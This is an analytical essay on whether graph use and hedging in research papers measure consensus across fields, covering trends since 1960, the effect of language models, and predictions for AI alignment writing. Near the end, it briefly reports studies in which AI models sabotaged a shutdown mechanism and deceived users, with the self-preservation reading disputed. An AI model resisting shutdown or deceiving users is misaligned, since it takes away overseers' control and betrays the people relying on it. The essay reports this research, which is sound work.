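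Two other measures compare the words in one three-year period with those in the next. The first, stability, is high when the same words stay common. Physics was the most stable, followed by chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. The second, rapid discovery, ignores how common words are and is high when few of them carry over. Chemistry scored highest, and biology also scored above physics. Economics and psychology changed less than sociology and political science, the reverse of what their reputations suggest. Differences in consensus accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in stability and 69 per cent of the variation in rapid discovery. All three scores come from the same abstracts, so they are not independent evidence.

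A field can also have a concentrated vocabulary without agreement. Economists who dispute whether a minimum wage reduces employment all write "minimum wage" and "employment", so a field with one fierce controversy could score higher than a field with ten settled topics. Kindel (2019) raises other doubts in *Measuring paradigmaticness*, a set of slides for a Princeton reading group. Evans and colleagues judged their measure partly by how well it matched academics' rankings, and titles and abstracts may reflect how scientists present their work more than its substance. Kindel also finds it counterintuitive that graphs should reflect consensus.

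### Could sample size produce the order?

The physics sample has 5.1 million words, 20 times as many as the sociology sample. From largest to smallest, the samples are physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, economics, psychology, sociology and political science. Evans and colleagues use the same order in their charts to rank the disciplines from hard to soft, except that they put mathematics before biology. If larger samples tend to score higher, sample size alone could produce much of the result.

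The scores probably depend on the length of the text. A title of ten different words scores 0 in any field, because no word repeats. As a text gets longer, the common words repeat while new rare words keep appearing, and each rare word raises the maximum entropy more than the actual entropy. For example, if the 100-word corpus gains five new words, each used once, its entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.16, but the maximum rises from 1.39 to 2.20 (ln 9). The score therefore rises from 0.32 to 0.47, even though the vocabulary has become wider.

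Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, give a formula that helps to estimate the size of this effect. It relies on Zipf's law, which holds that the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. For a large vocabulary, the entropy is then about ½ ln V + ln ln V, which makes the consensus score

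consensus ≈ ½ − (ln ln V) ÷ (ln V)

The first sociology sample has one of the smallest vocabularies in the data, 4,128 words, which gives a score of 0.245. The last physics sample has one of the larger ones, 27,119 words, which gives 0.272. The difference is 0.027, while the actual averages for the eight disciplines range from roughly 0.12 to 0.21, so by this estimate vocabulary size explains less than a third of the range. The true effect may be larger, because words beyond about the ten-thousandth most frequent are rarer in real texts than Zipf's law predicts, which further raises the scores of large vocabularies.

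A fair test needs samples of equal length. The word counts that Evans and colleagues report allow a partial one, because the samples grew over the years and some from different disciplines happen to be about the same size:

| Sample | Words | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1994–96 | 64,717 | 4,961 |
| Psychology, 2000–02 | 60,030 | 5,821 |
| Sociology, 2009–11 | 58,416 | 5,947 |
| Economics, 1994–96 | 59,432 | 5,980 |
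| Political science, 2009–11 | 59,781 | 6,435 |
| Mathematics, 2009–11 | 185,262 | 9,035 |
| Economics, 2009–11 | 185,383 | 9,318 |
| Biology, 2006–08 | 184,227 | 15,677 |
| Physics, 1991–93 | 452,734 | 16,461 |
| Chemistry, 1994–96 | 442,570 | 26,485 |

At about 60,000 words, psychologists, sociologists and economists use almost the same number of distinct words. In the larger samples, biologists and chemists use far more than mathematicians, economists and physicists, perhaps because they have so many species and compounds to name. So the range of vocabulary does not follow hardness when the samples are equally long. These counts don't show what the entropy scores would be at equal length, since those also depend on how often each word appears. But they weaken the argument that hard fields get their high scores by using narrower language.

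In their own checks, Evans and colleagues tried broader definitions of each discipline, phrases of up to five words, and a weighting that gives rare words more influence, and found similar results each time. Consensus scores based on two-word phrases correlated at 0.94 with those based on single words. They report no check that equalises the sample sizes. The smallest sample has roughly 17,000 words, so drawing that many at random from every sample would show how much of the order remains.

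Sampling could also account for much of the rapid discovery score. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that the number of distinct words in a text grows in proportion to its length raised to a power between 0.53 and 0.61, so doubling a text multiplies its distinct words by 1.44 to 1.53. Even if a language never changed, 44 to 53 per cent of the distinct words in one sample would be missing from another of the same length. The disciplines' rapid discovery scores cover a similar range, from about 0.40 to 0.55. Many of the words that seem to vanish between periods may be too rare to appear in both samples.

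### Disputes that authors mention

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, looked for explicit statements of disagreement in 145 million sentences that cite other work, from articles in Elsevier journals. They searched for 13 kinds of term, including "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", both alone and near words about studies, ideas, methods or results, for a total of 65 searches.

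Two of the seven authors tested the searches by reading 50 sentences from nearly every one and judging whether each sentence described a scientific disagreement, without knowing which field it came from. They agreed on 85.5 per cent of the sentences. The wording of a search made a large difference. Both readers accepted 80 per cent of the sentences with "contrast" near a word such as "theory", but only 20 per cent of those with "contrast" alone. Lamers and colleagues kept the 23 searches that reached at least 80 per cent.

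The share of citing sentences that these searches found was:

| Broad field | Citing sentences with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

These percentages underestimate total disagreement, because Lamers and colleagues preferred searches that returned few false matches to searches that caught most disagreements. The comparison between fields is more useful, though false matches are not spread evenly. "Conflict" is a research topic in international relations, for instance, and some mathematicians write about disproving theorems. If a fifth of the matches from the social sciences and humanities were false and none of those from the physical sciences were, the social rate would still be more than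 three times as high. Three quarters of the social matches would have to be false for the gap to disappear.

Differences in writing conventions are harder to rule out. Lamers and colleagues note that authors in many humanities fields conventionally present an argument by opposing earlier ones. Two fields with the same amount of disagreement could therefore differ in how often their authors state it, just as they could differ in how often their authors hedge.

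Commenting on Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, Stephen Cole argued that consensus at the research frontier is low in every discipline, and not significantly lower in the social sciences than in the natural sciences. If he is right, something other than consensus must explain why graph use and hedging in research articles differ between fields. But his evidence is mainly about how researchers judge new work, and two referees can accept a result while disagreeing about whether it deserves publication.

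Lamers and colleagues also divided the literature into 817 smaller fields, whose rates of disagreement did not always match those of their parent disciplines. Transport research had the highest rate within mathematics and computer science. Among the life and earth sciences, rates were high in marine and forest policy and in palaeontology, where researchers cannot test past events by rerunning them. Fields related to astronomy and superconductivity were above average for the physical sciences. Agreement also varies within superconductivity. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes using language models to extract claims from papers on high-temperature superconductors, and reports that the favoured mechanisms and types of evidence differ between families of materials. A single hedge rate for physics would average out these differences between and within fields.

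### Do hedges accompany open disagreement?

Lamers and colleagues treat hedging and disagreement as separate, since an author can hedge about a paper without claiming that it is wrong. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how often the two occur together. From biomedical records about viruses, they took about 35,500 sentences that mentioned conflicting or contradictory findings and about as many that did not. "May" appeared in 6.1 per cent of the first group and 3.2 per cent of the second, and "suggest" in 4.1 and 2.4 per cent. But "appear" was less than half as common in the first group as in the second, and "could" and "indicate" were also rarer in the first. "Inconclusive", which is not on the hedge list they used, was 42 times as common in the first group as in the second.

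Some hedges are therefore weak signs of open disagreement, and others are less common in the sentences about conflict. The two groups of sentences also differ in other ways. The sentences about conflict came from nearly 34,000 records and the others from fewer than 6,000, so the second group probably contains more sentences from the same abstracts, including descriptions of methods and results.

Chen and colleagues then compared 24 subject areas in an Elsevier database. For each area, they calculated the share of articles that contained at least one of the words "conflicting", "contradictory", "inconsistent", "discrepant" and "irreconcilable". The share for psychology was 32 per cent. They did not count hedges such as "may" and "perhaps", so this figure is not a hedge rate.

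Psychology had the highest rate, followed by business (28 per cent), the social sciences (26) and economics (25). Medicine had 20 per cent, the arts and humanities 18, and the two biological areas 15 and 16. Engineering had 9 per cent, mathematics 7, physics and astronomy 6, and chemistry 4.

Longer articles have more chances to include one of the five words. In Hyland's larger collection, articles averaged about 3,900 words in hard fields and 7,200 in soft ones. If the words occurred at random and at the same rate everywhere, and 9 per cent of the shorter articles contained one, 16 per cent of the longer articles would (1 − 0.91^(7,200 ÷ 3,900)). Length could explain less than half the gap between engineering and the social sciences.

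Words such as "conflicting" and "inconsistent" can also describe what researchers study rather than a dispute between them. One sentence Chen and colleagues give as an example of conflicting findings is about how the brain responds to conflicting information. Psychologists often study conflicting cues and inconsistent behaviour, which may partly explain why their field ranks first.

### How certain conclusions sound

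Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, measured the overall tone of a sentence instead of looking for particular words. They first compared five methods on 949 sentences they had labelled as uncertain, neutral or certain. The language model that Pei and Jurgens had trained to rate certainty matched the labels best, and did much better than a count of hedges from a list of 540. Shao and Sourati then used this model to score the concluding sentences of abstracts from ten fields.

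Conclusions sounded more certain in physics, mathematics, chemistry, computer science, materials science and electrical engineering than in psychology, sociology, economics and biology. This roughly matches the usual division between hard and soft fields, except that biology sounded the least certain of all ten.

Biology's low score may come partly from the method. Shao and Sourati gave each paper the score of its least certain concluding sentence, so an abstract with more concluding sentences has more chances of a low score. A quarter of the sentences in their labelled sample were uncertain. At that rate, an abstract with one concluding sentence would have a 25 per cent chance of including an uncertain one, and an abstract with three would have a 58 per cent chance. A field whose abstracts have longer conclusions would therefore score as less certain even if its individual sentences were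 as certain as those in other fields. The labelled sentences also came only from the life sciences, so it is unclear how accurate the model is for sociology or physics.

### Where the orders match

All of these measures put physics and chemistry at or near one end and the social sciences towards the other, but otherwise they agree less well. Biology is between the physical and social sciences in graph use and conflict words, but its conclusions sound less certain than those of the social sciences. Psychology ranks above economics and sociology in hardness and graph use, yet has the most articles with conflict words. Philosophy ranked first in Hyland's table for hedges and boosters combined, but the arts and humanities have fewer articles with conflict words than medicine.

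These measures support treating mathematics as an exception to the link between graphs and agreement. Mathematicians and computer scientists mention disagreement least, and mathematical conclusions sound relatively certain, even though mathematics journals print few graphs.

Chen and colleagues' rates of articles with conflict words allow a rough comparison with each marker. Among Smith and colleagues' seven disciplines, the softer ones tend to have higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.86 when the social sciences stand in for sociology. The hard-to-soft ranking used here nearly matches the disciplines' order in graph use. Six of Hyland's fields have approximate counterparts in Chen and colleagues' data: marketing, philosophy, sociology, biology, physics and engineering. Fields that hedge more also tend to have higher conflict-word rates, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

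Both correlations are high, but a marker that separated the natural sciences from other fields and was otherwise random would have an average correlation of 0.75 in the first comparison and 0.77 in the second. With so few fields, the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that graphs and hedges track open disagreement therefore comes mostly from the division between the natural sciences and other fields, and it does not favour one marker over the other.

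Identifying authors' positions on a specific question would come closer to measuring consensus than any of these counts. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes a trial in Bayesian cognitive science, which treats thinking as a form of probabilistic inference. Several language models sorted passages into ordered bands by the author's stance, and pairs of models chose the same band 78.4 per cent of the time. The models had the most trouble with hedged or ambiguous passages, so hedging makes an author's position harder to identify even for software that processes the whole passage.

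No published study appears to have measured graph area and hedging in the same papers. If papers vary within a field as much as the earlier examples assumed, hardness correlates at about 0.43 with a paper's graph area and −0.64 with its hedge rate. If hardness were the only link between the two markers, they would correlate at 0.43 × −0.64, or about −0.28. A study of roughly 100 papers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that correlation.

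A correlation among papers from a single field would be more informative, because hardness would be the same for all of them. If both markers respond to agreement, papers on settled questions should have more graphs and fewer hedges than papers on disputed ones. Researchers could sort the questions beforehand with searches like those of Lamers and colleagues, and compare papers that use the same kind of data.

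## Changes in scientific writing over time

A marker of consensus should change only when agreement in a field changes. Studies that follow the same fields over several decades help test whether hedging and graph use also change with researchers' software or stylistic preferences.

### Hedging since 1960

Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, counted hedges and boosters in 240 articles from education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. For each field they took four articles from each of five leading journals in 1960, 1990 and 2020. They searched for more than 200 expressions and checked every match in context. Converted to occurrences per 1,000 words, their rates were:

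| Field | Hedges 1960 | Hedges 1990 | Hedges 2020 | Boosters 1960 | Boosters 1990 | Boosters 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 14.4 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| History | 13.3 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Mechanical engineering | 12.7 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Physics | 11.8 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.4 |

Hedges fell by 36 to 40 per cent in all four fields. Boosters fell by about 35 per cent in education and history but by only 6 or 7 per cent in mechanical engineering and physics, and that smaller drop could be due to chance.

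Growing consensus might explain the drop in hedging since 1960 in any one of these fields, but it would be a strange coincidence if it had reduced hedging by almost the same proportion in all four. Other details also count against this explanation.

Yang and Guo found that hedges of plausibility, such as "may" and "suggest", made up 59 per cent of all hedges in both 1960 and 2020, while words such as "about" and "approximately" made up roughly 7 per cent. Growing consensus should reduce the first kind more than the second, because readers who accept a method need fewer reminders that a claim is only plausible, but a weight of "about four kilograms" stays approximate however much they agree.

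Hyland argues that writers need fewer hedges and fewer boosters when their readers share more background. This fits education and history, where the rates of both fell. It doesn't fit physics and engineering as well, because between 1960 and 1990 writers in those fields cut their use of hedges by a third but used boosters nearly as often as before.

Articles also grew longer in every field, which Fanelli and Glänzel treat as a sign of lower consensus. The average education article grew from about 2,700 words in 1960 to 8,100 in 2020, so the number of hedges in it rose from 38 to 71 even though the hedge rate fell. The lower hedge rate suggests that education researchers agree more than they used to, but the longer articles suggest that they agree less.

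A change in style explains the details better. In physics and engineering, "may" and "would" together fell by more than half, while "suggest" and "indicate" became slightly more common across the four fields. In education, verbs that point to evidence, such as "found" and "shown", rose from 38 to 62 per cent of the boosters that express certainty. Yang and Guo think that competition to publish encouraged firmer claims, and that the soft fields adopted a style already common in the hard ones. The timing fits, because the hard fields lost most of their hedges before 1990 and the soft fields after it. But Yang and Guo did not interview authors or editors, and they chose journals by their standing in 2019, so the 1960 articles may not represent what leading journals published then.

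Other studies report conflicting trends in the hard fields. Yang and Guo report that Hyland and Jiang found a decline in hedges and boosters in applied linguistics and sociology between 1965 and 2015. Both generally rose in biology and electrical engineering, although boosters fell slightly in biology. A study of biochemistry articles from 1972 to 2017 found fewer hedges and more boosters. Hedging has therefore declined fairly consistently in soft fields, while the trend in hard fields depends on which ones a researcher samples.

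In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) also found a significant decline in hedging, across 2,652 research articles published from 1997 to 2021 in *Science*, a journal that covers many fields. They propose that authors hedge less to promote their work, and report that the decline correlates with a measure of how positive the language is. That correlation is weak evidence of a shared motive. If time accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in each of two series, their correlation will be 0.8 or −0.8 even when nothing else connects them. A change in the mix of fields that *Science* publishes could also lower the average without any author hedging less.

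### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many researchers soon began to draft or edit their papers with language models. This shift is a useful test because the tool spread within two or three years, while agreement in most fields probably changed little.

*SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from four conferences on machine learning and language processing. The collection has 16,754 papers from before the release and 28,192 from after it. The frequency of ten hedges, including "may", "likely" and "suggest", fell by 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of seven assertive words, including "demonstrate" and "outperform", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

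The decline in hedging is small in absolute terms. An average abstract has 177 words, so the decline amounts to one fewer hedge in every 13 abstracts. If one abstract were drawn at random from each period, the earlier one would have the higher hedge rate about 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Jang and colleagues argue that changing norms would have raised assertive language as hedging fell, so the loss of hedges alone points to language models. But authors in physics and engineering cut their hedges by a third between 1960 and 1990 with little change in boosters, before they had language models. Jang and colleagues also compare only two periods, so they cannot distinguish a sudden drop in 2023 from a slow decline already under way. Hedging did fall at both NeurIPS (31.1 per cent) and ICLR (20.7 per cent), the two conferences with papers from both periods, so the addition of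 new conferences does not explain the decline.

Estimates of language model use also cast doubt on whether the models caused the whole decline in hedging. Jang and colleagues cite a study which found that models had substantially modified about 22.5 per cent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later period and the other abstracts stayed the same, hedging could have fallen by 22.5 per cent only if the models deleted every hedge from the abstracts they modified. If the share were 45 per cent, they would have had to delete half. Either authors at these conferences used models much more than computer scientists in general, or part of the decline has another cause.

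In *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, Sanger and Maurer (2026) studied 149,452 engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025. They looked for style words, such as "enhance" and "underscore", that had become far more common than their earlier trends predicted. They then flagged any abstract that contained at least two of the common marker words and two of the rare ones. The share of abstracts flagged rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to 18.8 per cent in 2025. Hedging dropped noticeably from about 2024, more in the flagged abstracts than in the rest.

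This is better evidence that language models are involved, because it compares abstracts from the same years and publishers. But nobody knows which authors used a model, and the choice of marker words could produce part of the result. One of the marker words is "demonstrate", and an author who writes "the results demonstrate" doesn't need "the results suggest". The flagged abstracts might therefore contain fewer hedges even if people had written all of them. Sanger and Maurer could check this with the roughly 900 abstracts from 2000 to 2022 that their rule flagged by mistake. If those also have few hedges, the marker words are partly responsible.

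Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, dealt more directly with earlier trends. They studied 638,937 abstracts of preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. For each month they fitted

rate = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T

where t counts the months from the start, I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and T counts the months after the release. β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend. A negative β₃ doesn't have to mean that hedging fell. If the rate had been rising by 0.10 a year and then rose by 0.04, the change in trend would be −0.06.

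The trend in hedging turned downward in preprints on artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, most strongly in artificial intelligence, but upward in medical preprints. If language models simply removed hedges, the medical trend should also have turned downward. Medical authors may use the models differently, or the comparison may be poor, because the medical records begin in June 2019 and so most of the months before ChatGPT fall within the COVID-19 pandemic.

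Hubarava and Ineichen state that their design cannot show that language models caused the changes, because translation software, editors and fashion may have changed too. They also tested false release dates in earlier years. The true date gave the largest change in trend for 19 of the 20 results they show, but that check did not include hedging.

A more direct test would be to give a language model abstracts written before 2022, ask it to polish them, and count the hedges before and after. The result would depend on the instructions, since Liao and colleagues found that models add qualifications when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. This experiment would show how models change a text, and surveys could show how often authors use them. Growing agreement could still explain the recent declines, but none of the three studies measured agreement.

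### Graphs and tables in *Cell*

Tools have also changed how many graphs authors print. Ariga and Tashiro counted the graphics in 20 research articles from the journal *Cell* for every fifth year from 1974 to 2014. Data visualisations, their category for charts and similar images, fell from 112 in 1974 to 65 in 1984. The count was back at 112 by 1994 and reached 551 in 2014, or nearly 28 per article.

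Meanwhile the number of tables in the articles fell from 40 in 1974 to 11 in 2014, but the online supplements to the 2014 articles contained another 38, bringing the total to 49, nine more than in 1974. Some of these tables were spreadsheets too large for a printed page, so authors had a practical reason to put them online. The supplements also held 471 more data visualisations.

These are counts of data visualisations, and fractional graph area may have risen much less. The average article grew from 6.9 to 13.2 pages, so data visualisations per page rose from about 0.8 to 2.1. If the average visualisation had shrunk to 39 per cent of its former share of a page, fractional graph area would not have changed. Visualisations probably did shrink somewhat, because *Cell* has limited articles to seven or eight figures and tables since 1993, and authors responded by packing more panels into each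 figure.

Ariga and Tashiro suggest several causes for the increase in graphs. Automated equipment let biologists run more experiments, and software such as Excel made charts easy to draw. Bar charts multiplied, while the number of line graphs changed much less. Authors may also add graphs to rule out other interpretations before a reviewer raises them. In that case the extra graphs would be a response to expected objections, as in Latour's account of the neutrino detector, rather than a sign of agreement.

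With only 20 articles per year, one unusual paper can shift the totals, but a fivefold increase is too large to dismiss. It shows that the number of graphs can multiply during a period when new instruments and software give authors ample reason to print more. Because nobody measured agreement among cell biologists alongside the graphs, the increase doesn't prove that agreement stayed the same.

### Does the order of fields survive?

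Defenders of these markers can reply that they only need the markers to rank fields. If every field loses the same share of its hedges, papers in the softest field still hedge the most. Likewise, if software doubles graph use in every field, physics papers still have more graphs than sociology papers.

Yang and Guo's hedge rates support this reply. Education came first in all three years, followed by history, mechanical engineering and physics. If the order were random each year, the chance of both later years matching 1960 would be 1 in 576 (24 × 24).

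The size of the gap was much less stable. The two soft fields together hedged 13 per cent more than the two hard ones in 1960, 47 per cent more in 1990 and 16 per cent more in 2020. Someone who compared only 1960 with 1990 would have concluded that the gap was widening. The gap in 2020 was 1.2 hedges per 1,000 words. If articles vary as much as those in Hu and Cao's study, its standard error was 1.0, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

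Counting boosters as well as hedges changes the order of the fields. In 1990 the two soft fields had the highest combined rates. By 2020 they had the lowest, with 13.2 per 1,000 words in education and 14.3 in history, compared with 15.5 in physics and 17.1 in mechanical engineering. The 2020 order is the opposite of what Hyland and Takimoto found. Yang and Guo's word list explains some of the difference, because it includes superlatives such as "highest", which engineers use to describe measurements. But boosters that express certainty were also more common in their hard fields.

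Language models could disturb the order further because fields adopt them at different rates. Sanger and Maurer flagged 34.6 per cent of abstracts in construction journals in 2025 and 12.9 per cent in geotechnical (soil and rock) journals. If authors in both subfields hedged equally when writing unaided, and a model removed half the hedges from each abstract it was used on, construction would lose 17 per cent of its hedges and geotechnical engineering 6 per cent. Construction abstracts would then have about 12 per cent fewer hedges than geotechnical ones, only because more of their authors used a model.

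Even if writing in every field drifts by the same amount, texts from different years can't be compared directly. Physicists in 1960 used 11.8 hedges per 1,000 words, and education researchers in 2020 used 8.8. Judged by hedge rate alone, 1960 physics would seem softer than 2020 education research. Assessing a new field, such as AI alignment, therefore requires comparison texts from the same years.

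A stable order is also weaker evidence than it seems, because lasting differences in either agreement or convention would produce it. A better test would remove the drift that all fields share by measuring each field's change relative to the average. If education's hedge rate falls by 3 per 1,000 words while the average field's falls by 2, education's has fallen by 1 relative to the average. Researchers could then check whether fields with such relative falls also have fewer open disputes, which they could measure each year with searches like those of Lamers and colleagues.

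Detecting whether hedging has changed more in one field than in another would take far more data than anyone has yet collected by hand. If the standard deviation within each field is 4.5 hedges per 1,000 words, a study needs about 635 articles per field at each date to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that two fields' changes differ by 1 hedge per 1,000 words. Yang and Guo had 20, enough to detect only a difference of about 5.6, which is larger than the total fall in three of their four fields. The articles would also have to come from the same kinds of journals throughout, and the word list would have to include expressions that became popular late in the period.

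The obvious next step for graphs is to measure recent volumes of the 57 journals in Cleveland's survey, with and without their supplements. Ariga and Tashiro covered only one journal, so their counts show that graph use can change greatly, but not whether fields still rank in the same order.

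## How alignment writing would score

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend. No published study appears to have counted graphs or hedges in alignment papers, reports or posts, so any score for the field is a prediction.

The closest study is Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which checked ten alignment papers for five features. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainty of their results, and none cited an independent test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 60 to 98 per cent for the first feature and 0 to 28 per cent for the second. One serious section on limitations was also enough for a paper to count as having the first feature, however the rest of the paper was worded.

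In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie found almost no structured or numerical statements of uncertainty. If that is typical, alignment researchers express most of their doubt in ordinary sentences, where counting hedging words might detect it.

### Where alignment researchers publish

The main historical evidence is *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), in which Kirchner and colleagues compared 707 arXiv papers with 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

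A count limited to papers would therefore have missed much of the field's theory in 2022. The split may be different now, and it depends on how researchers gather the documents. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of the study, Kirchner and colleagues report a surprising drop in arXiv papers in recent years. They then found that the drop was spurious and corrected the published dataset.

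### Predictions for four kinds of writing

The graph shares in this table are rough guesses. The hedge rates are relative to machine-learning papers from the same year, because absolute rates depend on the word list.

| Kind of writing | Predicted graph share | Predicted hedge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental papers | 5 to 12% | Slightly higher |
| Laboratory reports | 3 to 10% | Higher, but hard to count |
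| Mathematical theory | Under 2% | Lower |
| Forum posts | Mostly under 3% | Much higher |

Experimental papers report measurements that are easy to graph, such as how often a model deceives its users under each of several conditions. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) gives a median of four figures for computer science preprints. If all four were graphs and each filled a fifth of a page, they would take up 8 per cent of a ten-page paper. The readers of experimental papers are mostly machine-learning researchers who know the methods, so the papers can describe set-ups and results with little hedging. They probably hedge more when they move from a measured behaviour to a claim about a model's motives or about systems not yet built.

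Researchers also hedge when their experiments are small. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to correct faults in other models. When the researchers removed the forum where five agents read one another's results, the agents' score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. The researchers call this and similar results "suggestive" because they ran each condition only once, so the hedge doesn't indicate a dispute.

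Experimental papers could also have many graphs without much agreement. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception and self-preservation. They scored the same model responses in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which model judged the responses and how they treated borderline scores. Two papers could therefore graph the same responses, and one paper's bars could be three and a half times as tall as the other's.

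Gupta and colleagues also describe a dispute over experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The original study presented the sabotage as self-preservation, but later investigators attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Both sides can plot their results, and every graph adds to the field's FGA. Gupta and colleagues consider this area "arguably in a pre-paradigmatic state", and a high FGA would not show that.

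Laboratory reports include the documents companies release with new models and the frameworks that contain their safety rules. They present many evaluation results in bar charts, but they also have long passages on policy and safeguards. Their readers include regulators and customers as well as researchers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) defines frontier AI safety claims partly by their potential to inform public governance, standards or procurement. A company that expects regulators and customers to rely on its claims has good reason to word them cautiously, which should raise the hedge rate.

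A word list would miss some of this caution. "We found no dangerous capabilities in the tests we ran" is a carefully limited claim, but it contains no hedging words. In safety frameworks, the list would make the opposite error. It would count the "may" in "we may delay the release" as a hedge, although the word gives the company discretion and expresses no doubt. *Silent Revision* (2026) uses a method that suits these frameworks better, coding changes in how strongly they oblige the company to act.

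Mathematical alignment theory should have few graphs, for the same reason as the rest of mathematics, and a low hedge rate. Thelwall found that nearly every article in most journals contained at least one hedge, but fewer did in *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, perhaps because formal results are certain. A theorem about an idealised agent is as certain as any other theorem, but researchers may disagree about whether the agent resembles a real AI system. A paper with twenty pages of proofs and two pages on that question will have a low hedge rate even if the field is divided over the paper's assumptions.

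Forum posts should vary the most. Many are conceptual arguments with nothing to plot, while others summarise an experiment and reuse its graphs. Readers can object in public within minutes, and authors write in the first person, so phrases such as "I think" should be common. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) reports 303 uses of "I think" per million words in answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. That is 0.3 per 1,000 words, ten times the rate Takimoto found for "think" in natural science articles but less than a quarter of the rate in the humanities.

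Forum posts often begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident the author is. *Epistemic status*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes several examples. One author was uncertain but had "removed most weasel words for clarity", so a count of hedges would make the post look more confident than its author was. Another reported how many hours the work had taken, which helps readers judge how far to trust it but contains no hedge. The notes are not always serious, and in the LessWrong discussion *Feature idea epistemic status*, one contributor complained that authors use them to show how witty they are. A study of forum posts should therefore have people rate the notes separately from the text.

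### How the mix of papers and posts changes the score

A score for the whole field would depend on how much of each kind of writing the sample contains. Suppose that graphs take up 12 per cent of the page area in papers and 2 per cent in posts, once somebody has laid the posts out as pages of the same size. If s is the share of pages that come from papers, then

FGA = 0.12 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s)

If papers go from 60 to 80 per cent of the pages, the field's FGA rises by a quarter, from 0.08 to 0.10, even though the papers and posts themselves have not changed and researchers agree no more than they did.

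Hedging would shift too. If papers have 8 hedges per 1,000 words and posts have 14, the combined rate falls from 10.4 to 9.2 as papers' share of the words rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Both markers would then suggest that the field had become harder, even though its researchers had only moved some of their work from a forum to conferences.

The result also depends on whether each document or each page gets equal weight. In Kirchner and colleagues' comparison, papers made up 25 per cent of the documents. If the average paper had 20 pages and the average post 6, papers would make up 52 per cent of the pages. With the graph shares above, the FGA would be 7.2 per cent by page and 4.5 per cent by document. Reporting papers and posts separately avoids the problem. If a single figure is needed, giving each kind of writing the same weight every year would make it comparable across years.

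### A fair comparison

Alignment papers need a baseline of machine-learning papers from the same venues and years, because both markers can change over time. Jang and colleagues found that hedging fell after ChatGPT's release and that the average full paper grew from about 9,400 to 13,900 words. Making a paper 48 per cent longer without adding graphs reduces its graph share by about a third.

Keywords alone are not enough to find the alignment papers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) searched more than 37,000 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Annotators then read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers and judged that 497 focused on alignment. Those 497 could serve as the alignment sample, with other Anthology papers from the same venues and years as the baseline.

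Both samples also need the same word list and matching rules. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists 12 hedges, including "might", "perhaps" and "unclear". Its rules match only whole words, so "maybe" does not count as "may". They also skip any hedge with a negative such as "not" or "never" among the three words before it. The second rule would skip "seem" in "The results do not seem robust", although it is still a hedge there. Two people should therefore check the matches in context without knowing which sample they came from.

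Comparing papers with posts is harder because researchers tend to publish on different subjects in each. The best solution is to compare results that the same authors wrote up in both forms. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge safety research proposals, and it appeared both as a paper and as a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The study by Kirchner and colleagues also exists in both forms.

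The authors, the evidence and the level of agreement in the field are the same for both versions, so a consistent difference in hedging would come from the genre, including its readers and what authors leave out of the shorter version. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 4.5 hedges per 1,000 words, 40 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 2 hedges per 1,000 words.

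### Counting by hand

The abstracts by Baig and colleagues (211 words), Gupta and colleagues (126 words) and Navaie (209 words) contain none of the ten hedges that Jang and colleagues counted: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely".

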